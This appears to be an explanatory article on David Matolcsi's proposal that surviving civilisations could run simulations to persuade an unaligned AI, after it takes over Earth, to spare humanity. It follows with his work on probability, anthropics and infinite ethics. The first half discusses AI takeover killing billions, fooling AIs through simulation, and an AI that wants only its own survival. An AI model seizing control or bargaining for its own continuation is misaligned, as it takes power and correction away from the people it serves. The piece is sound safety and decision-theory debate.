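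Matolcsi and Greenblatt have the stronger arguments in this exchange, but they don't show that the odds are comfortable. A success rate of one in 10 billion would be far above 2⁻⁷⁵ but still far too low to justify a year's delay, as both acknowledged.

Greenblatt also proposed improving the odds by pooling the risk with aliens. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing to their AI. If the winners agree to ransom the losers, a planet dies only when all three lose, so its risk falls from one in two to one in eight. Soares doubted that competent species would join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a throat tumour who asks healthy non-smokers to share his medical bills. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before anyone knew who would smoke. His "wild guess" was a 35 per cent chance that such schemes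 would matter, or 20 per cent if he adopted Soares's pessimism. He thought simple kindness from other civilisations was more likely to save people.

### Who would pay

Soares also doubted that survivors would want to spend their wealth this way. He guessed that one big universe allows more than twice as much happiness as two small ones, so the trade would be a poor use of resources. Matolcsi found this baffling. If everyone now alive got an equal share of the universe, about 80 people would together own one part in 100 million, and he is sure that more than 80 would contribute. He added that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't give a billionth of the future to prevent it, should admit that the children are not their main concern.

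Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance, while he was still frightened. A million years after a happy outcome, with his friends safe, he might no longer want to give up ten planets to save one. The post is part of the plan, because he hopes that an AI will read it, conclude that some humans really would make this trade, and infer that people in more successful civilisations would too.

Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the idea later, because acausal trade might expose people to blackmail in ways nobody yet understands. Wei Dai, who devised an influential theory of how to decide in such cases, doubted that a promise was possible, because nothing done today can bind anyone after superintelligence arrives. He compared it to a child swearing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult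 would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour the promise if it cost one part in 100 million of the fortune. Dai wasn't persuaded, because extra money matters less to people the more they have, but each planet lost would still matter to someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives.

The AI doesn't need to be certain of a reward, though, because doubling the reward can make up for halving its probability. This objection therefore defeats the argument only if almost nobody in the future would want to reward the AI.

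### Whether the AI could tell

The AI must also find the simulation convincing. Matolcsi expects this to be easy for a civilisation that controls galaxies, since it would only have to fool an AI just clever enough to take over one planet. The simulators could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts, and the AI couldn't know what physics or computing power existed outside its world. If all else failed, they could let life evolve on a real planet under a sky of fake stars.

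Soares thought there was a deeper difficulty, which was that the simulators don't know which AIs really arose in other branches, and there are vastly more plausible histories than real ones. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost impossible to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Nearly all simulated AIs would therefore be ones that never really existed, so a real AI could be almost certain that it was real.

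Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant. It may notice that its planet's gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, but it doesn't know whether such details are more common in real histories than in simulated ones. It finds them equally surprising in either case, so they don't change its odds of being in a simulation.

After a long and frustrating exchange in the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms and called his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect", but he didn't accept the broader conclusion. He argued that if the simulators can find real aliens who are about to lose control of an AI, they don't need to hide. They could openly buy whatever the AI has kept of its makers.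 Soares thinks people should expect this kind of sale if anything of them survives, and the buyers might want human minds for purposes of their own. When a later commenter defended the original objection, he agreed that fooling a real superintelligence might be very hard. That matters less for Matolcsi's scheme, because the AI has to decide while it is young.

### Rival simulators

Even an AI that strongly suspects it is in a simulation has to guess what the simulators want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi thinks the AI would ask who could be interested in Earth at this point in its history. He considers humanity's descendants an obvious answer. He grants that there may be many other reasons to simulate Earth, perhaps so many that the AI stops trying to please anyone. In 2026 he addressed the broader problem of assigning probabilities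 in such questions.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argued that an unaligned AI could also run simulations after winning, in which young AIs that ignore humans do well. If it nearly always wins, it has far more resources for simulations than the few human survivors. He expected humanity's share in any bargain to be roughly proportional to its chance of winning, which might keep people alive for a billion years or for only one year.

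Matolcsi replied that the prizes would take most of the resources, since simulations need few. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to outbid the people who want to save the Earth. Greenblatt added that even a share of one part in 100 million should be enough to keep people alive. This answers Bushnaq's objection if humanity's chances are reasonable, but not if they are tiny.

### How the AI thinks and what it wants

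Soares insisted that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Suppose humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion simulations there. If we count copies, the AI is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than not. But if it cares about how much of reality it turns into paperclips, it will notice that the survivors own only a billionth of what it could seize for itself, however many simulations they run. If it cares instead about its own experiences, counted copy by copy, then creating copies to influence it amounts to a threat, and Soares expects a sensible AI to ignore threats.

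Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner would not need the simulations, and that a reliable prediction and a large enough reward would do. He denied that he was making threats, because every AI he creates should end up better off for having existed, even one that refuses the deal. He kept the simulations for AIs that are not ideal reasoners. The first AI to take over might never have considered acausal trade but still wonder whether its world is real. Greenblatt pointed to another problem with relying on prediction alone. Most of the sacrifice the AI makes to spare people comes during and just after its takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations would do.

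An AI might also dismiss all this as fantasy and prefer to take Earth. Matolcsi considers this a serious possibility. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would struggle to take over the world, but he acknowledges that some politically shrewd people would never take such an argument seriously. Most of the discussion in the thread was about whether the trade would work if the AI reasoned well, so it barely addressed this problem.

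The AI's goals could also prevent a deal. If an AI loved hunting foxes, the simulators might offer it 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones, but other goals might be too cruel for any compromise.

The post also describes a better bargain with an AI that wants only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50 per cent chance if it only spared them, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it did neither. In the thread, Matolcsi accepted that the bargain would probably fail, since others could make rival offers to such an AI.

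### What he still promises

Even if the trade works, many people could die. Matolcsi would reduce the prize for each person the AI kills, but a few planets are trivial compared with being the first AI to control the universe. He doubts that an AI would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might bomb the United States if that helped it win. He endorses Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. He concludes only that nobody should put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80 per cent without answering his argument.

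The trade is a loss for total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it occurs, because it gives up ten planets that could hold happy lives to save one. Matolcsi admits this and says he has grown more sympathetic to their view. He also agrees that keeping only the Earth and losing the rest of the universe would be a tragedy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described such trades as a multiplier on success, since humanity has something to trade only in worlds where it solves alignment. On that view, such trades are no reason to work less hard on preventing a takeover.

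In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi promised to announce within two weeks whether he had found a serious flaw in the plan or still stood by it. In the thread under the post, he said he still stood by it, with qualifications. He accepted Shlegeris's advice against a firm commitment. But he said that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. Unless a new objection has turned up by then, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own share of the universe on it. He invited others to make the same loose promise. If he were writing the post again, he would put more stress on the idea of insurance between young civilisations that don't yet know their chances, but he still thinks most people do better to picture the simulations than to reason about acausal trade.

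## Probability, infinite ethics and decisions

Matolcsi's scheme for bargaining with an unaligned AI depends on the probability the AI assigns to being in a simulation. In his 2026 sequence, *Probabilities and Infinities*, he argues that questions like this have no good answer in terms of probability. He would rather ask which action does the most good across all the worlds a person might be in. This requires deciding how much each world should count, which takes up most of the sequence.

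He thinks most of the ideas are not new. He builds on Wei Dai, Christiano, Scott Garrabrant, Richard Ngo and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and says he knows little of the academic literature.

### What a probability is

Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain tomorrow can't be describing the true quantum randomness in the weather, because they have no idea how large it is. On the frequentist view, the figure is the share of similar past days on which it rained. In the first post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi objects that it is unclear which days count as similar. The frequentist method helps even less with a one-off question, such as whether the war between Russia and Ukraine will end in 2026.

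On the subjective Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. Matolcsi finds this view appealing, but if a friend believed there was a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, he would want to be able to call that a mistake and not just a difference in taste.

One remedy is Solomonoff induction, a rule for what to believe before seeing any evidence. It assumes that a computer program produces everything a person observes, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A program in which the sun stops rising on 1 June needs an extra instruction, so it starts out less likely.

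But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that builds in the claim that Bigfoot is in the next room. Defenders reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, which enough evidence will outweigh. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide, on the evidence he has, whether to enter the room. He also sees no reason to be certain that the universe is computable. He borrows Christiano's worry that advanced civilisations could run so many simulations of people making important decisions that the rule's predictions would mostly reflect what the simulators wanted.

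A commenter raised a more basic objection. Given a long run of the binary digits of pi, an ideal predictor would recognise them and predict the next one. Someone who doesn't recognise them can still reasonably give even odds, so a good probability can't simply be a guess at the probability an ideal predictor would assign.

### Money, chocolate and distant planets

Matolcsi prefers to define a probability by the odds at which a person would be equally happy to take either side of a bet. He tests this definition on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes.

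Suppose that at each waking she risks $1 to win $2 on heads. Half the time she wins $2, and half the time she loses $1 twice, so she breaks even on average. Those odds correspond to a probability of 1/3.

Money can distort such bets, however. A prize of ten dollars is worth little if it comes only after hyperinflation. So Matolcsi tries chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to have a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number generator comes up with chance p. If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. But if repeating an identical experience adds nothing, she cares only about the chance of having at least one piece, and she is indifferent when

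1/2 = p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2,

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability" now depends on her views about the value of repeated experiences. One commenter replied that no human being could have exactly the same experience twice, so the two pieces should count double.

Matolcsi's preferred prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. With this prize, the answer is 1/3 again, and he uses it for everyday questions such as rain, assuming the world is material and not a simulation. The prize doesn't work for the question "Are we in a simulation?", because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

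Such questions belong to anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. Two rules dominate the field:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers of some chosen kind in your world.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain in your situation.

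In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, SSA usually gives heads a probability of 1/2, while SIA gives it 1/3 because there are two wakings after tails and only one after heads. Matolcsi finds SIA "closer to the mark", but would rather not choose between them. He asks instead what the bet is, or what action someone has to decide on.

Some readers thought Matolcsi had found faults in particular definitions of probability, not in probability itself. One added that people have reasons for betting as they do, and that an account of probability should explain those reasons. The betting definition is weak on this point, since we can use it to describe the friend who believes in Bigfoot but not to explain why he is wrong.

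### An apple tree in an infinite universe

The second post begins with infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes when the total amount of good may be infinite. If the universe already has infinitely many apple trees, planting another leaves the number unchanged, even though it seems like a good thing to do. Similarly, an infinite grid of houses, each with three happy people and one unhappy one, seems better than a grid with the proportions reversed, yet moving people between houses would turn one into the other.

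Assuming that the universe is finite doesn't remove the problem, because even a 1 per cent chance that it is infinite would dominate an ordinary expected value calculation. There are also infinitely many hypotheses about a single world, including one in which a hippo drinks all the rain before it falls. Matolcsi concludes that any decision needs weights that add up to a finite total.

UDASSA provides such weights. The name stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", and the idea goes back to Dai's mailing list in the late 1990s, though Dai has since rejected it. It extends Solomonoff induction from predictions to moments of experience. The weight of an experience x is

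w(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program),

where the sum covers every program that outputs x. (The total stays finite if no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.) The shortest programs contribute most. If the shortest program for one experience is 100 bits long and the shortest for another is 110, the first experience weighs about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much.

A typical program is thought to describe a universe and then specify where in it to find the experience. Both parts matter because a universe with simple laws could contain an enormous number of people. Since the weights of all experiences have a finite sum, the apple tree makes a difference again, adding value in proportion to the weight of the experiences it improves.

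The same limit gives a reason to refuse a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises to create an unimaginable number of happy people by magic. Without the limit, a large enough promise could justify paying, however unlikely the stranger is to keep it. With the limit, the promise can't be worth more than the total weight of all moments. If the moment of eating a five-dollar ice cream already has a small share of that total, a sufficiently unlikely promise isn't worth the five dollars.

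UDASSA also helps with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from drifting atoms after the stars have burned out. Given infinite time, they would vastly outnumber ordinary brains, so someone who simply counted brains would conclude that theirs was probably a Boltzmann brain. Matolcsi argued that Boltzmann brains have almost no weight, because specifying the location of one takes an immense number of bits. A commenter pointed out that it takes fewer bits to describe an ordinary person and then ask for the first copy among the drifting atoms. If that takes 20 extra bits, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction and added it to the post. He still thinks the weight is small enough to ignore, especially as nobody can do much for a Boltzmann brain.

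### Obelisks and reality

If simple descriptions carry more weight, civilisations have a reason to make themselves easy to describe. Drawing on a comment by Greenblatt and Vivek Hebbar, Matolcsi imagines a civilisation that builds the biggest golden obelisk in the universe and holds a party around it. The party gains weight because a short program can find it, so other civilisations build bigger obelisks until everyone has wasted their resources. People could also write a program for a perfect world, too large to run, and put copies of it across the galaxies. This would make the program easy to locate, which would supposedly make the perfect world more real.

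Some supporters of UDASSA treat the weights as amounts of reality. Matolcsi can't believe this. If the far side of his room had less reality than the near side, he would notice nothing when he walked across. He prefers Garrabrant's view that the weights measure how much a person cares about each world. On this view, the weights no longer have to come from one correct programming language, because choosing them is part of choosing one's values.

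Carlsmith is open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning, but doubts that it helps much with anthropics. He grants that it handles infinities better than SSA or SIA, as well as cases where it is unclear how many observers there are. However, it can give identical people very different weights. In one of his examples, people wake in identical numbered rooms, and the shortest program for locating each person uses their room number in binary. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three digits longer than room 1, and each extra digit divides the weight by three in the code he uses. The person in room 1 therefore gets 27 times the weight of the person in room 10. Treating the weights as how much one cares about each person doesn't make this much more attractive, since it would mean caring less about someone's suffering because of their room number.

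Carlsmith admits that the shortest program probably wouldn't use room numbers. But nobody knows what it would use, so people can easily read the conclusions they already wanted into the theory. Matolcsi uses this point to defend giving up the exact formula, which he says never helped people agree on the weights.

### Choosing what to care about

The third post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, starts from moral non-realism, the view that there is no objective morality. Matolcsi still thinks he can make better or worse decisions by his own values, and he hopes to work those values out properly if the world becomes safer. Until then, he mostly wants to keep options open, for instance by making sure humanity doesn't lose control to AI.

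Matolcsi makes decisions in a way close to Dai's updateless decision theory. When he decides whether to take an umbrella, he considers all the choices, across possible worlds, that follow from the same reasoning, and adds up their weighted consequences. This reduces his worry about simulations. Even if most copies of him are simulated, the copy in the real world can affect the whole future, so its choices matter far more.

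Matolcsi calls his own proposal Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. It allows many ways of weighting worlds and moments, which he calls distributions, whereas UDASSA uses a single formula. He gives each distribution a share of his concern and tries to raise the average amount of good within it. No distribution can count for more than its share. If one covers all of space and has a 2 per cent share, discovering a hundred times as many stars leaves that share at 2 per cent.

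Garrabrant's weights favour mathematically simple worlds. Matolcsi sees no reason to care only about those, and gives simplicity about 0.1 per cent of his initial concern. The rest goes to what he calls "mystical" distributions, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. But he sees no dragons, and objects fall according to simple laws, so he can affect a dramatic world only if, say, a god who loves drama has an odd reason to care about a world like this one. He gives such stories 0.1 per cent as well, then cuts that to a quarter because they are so contrived. The mystical distributions then contribute about 0.025 per cent and simplicity 0.1 per cent, so the mystical ones account for about a fifth of his influence.

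He lowers this to 1 per cent because he lives at an unusually important time in a world that looks material, and because he has little idea what would help in the other worlds. In practice, this means he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often. He gives existing religions about one ten-thousandth of his influence. A promise of infinite reward can't increase that share, so Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of heaven outweighs everything else, doesn't work.

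### A million possible universes

Matolcsi's most detailed example is based on Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who uses SIA to favour whichever theory implies more observers. Suppose there are a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. Theory A implies that all of them can support life, and theory B implies that only one can, but not which one. Even if scientists find the theories equally plausible, the odds of B under SIA are about one in a million, because a million times as many worlds have life if A is true. Matolcsi thinks this is far too much confidence in A.

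Under OSAC, he cares about averages over all the worlds and also over only those with life. He assumes that people in every inhabited world reason as he does, so that together they can affect all of those worlds. With the broadest distribution set at 1, his illustrative weights are:

| Worlds in the average | Weight | Amount he can affect |
|---|---|---|
| All, under either theory | 1 | 0.5 |
| All, under A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
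| All, under B | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| With life, under either theory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With life, under A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With life, under B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Almost all his influence under B comes from the last row, which is about 4 per cent of the total. If he can't really affect averages that include lifeless worlds, only the last three rows count, and B's share rises to 8.3 per cent. So he would bet against B, but not at odds of a million to one.

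Now suppose B had predicted that the one habitable world would have the constant 343,551, and scientists then measured exactly that. SIA still gives B only 50 per cent, since each theory has one inhabited world with that constant. Matolcsi would bet on B as if it were almost certain. People who measured other values are no longer in his position, so he has very little influence on any average except the one over worlds with life under B.

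He also tried to apply OSAC to the question of why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life requires several unlikely steps, the chance of completing them grows as a power of the time available. With three such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has roughly a thousand times the chance. Many planets will outlast the Earth, so most civilisations should arise much later than ours. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), Robin Hanson and his co-authors proposed that "grabby" aliens, who expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy, will fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky has to arise before they do.

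The choice between anthropic rules matters here too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes one possible world in which only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become grabby. SIA favours such worlds because they contain many civilisations at our stage, which can all see empty skies only if few of them expand. Matolcsi also takes the stakes into account, since more aliens would leave humanity a smaller share of the universe to influence. He later withdrew the calculation in his third post and referred readers to a newer one.

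### Averages, totals and arbitrary weights

OSAC uses averages, so it resembles average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average wellbeing rather than the largest total. Matolcsi says the average utilitarians he has met would generally like a few million very happy people to live on Earth and leave space alone. He disagrees, because some of his averages cover all branches of the quantum multiverse. If people with good values stay at home while cruel civilisations settle the stars in other branches, the average will mostly reflect the cruel ones. His conclusion is therefore closer to that of total utilitarians, though he would still choose certain survival on Earth over a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe.

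The same reasoning suggests that people who care only about reducing suffering should want humanity to expand if its descendants will suffer less than the average civilisation. Matolcsi is least comfortable with this conclusion, because adding happy people here does nothing for victims elsewhere. He accepts that someone could avoid the conclusion by refusing to average over living beings.

One commenter asked why the share of Matolcsi's concern that goes to simple worlds should equal the chance that simple worlds offer a way to influence dramatic ones. Matolcsi replied that both depend on how strange it is to value mathematical simplicity. That is a reason for the two numbers to be related, but the figure of one fifth depends on their being equal.

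Another commenter objected to describing beliefs as care at all, saying that people expect the sun to rise because they trust induction, not because they care more about worlds where it does. Matolcsi would say that trusting induction is itself a choice about which worlds to act for. But then someone who cared only about worlds where the sun fails to rise would have different values, not a false belief, and it would again be hard to correct the friend who expects Bigfoot.

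Matolcsi's main worry is that he could adjust the weights until he got the answer he wanted. In the million-worlds example, giving a tenth as much weight to the separate averages for A and B would reduce 8.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. He would like to test whether different people who use OSAC reach similar conclusions about puzzles he hasn't discussed. He expects they would if they thought hard enough, but he isn't sure.
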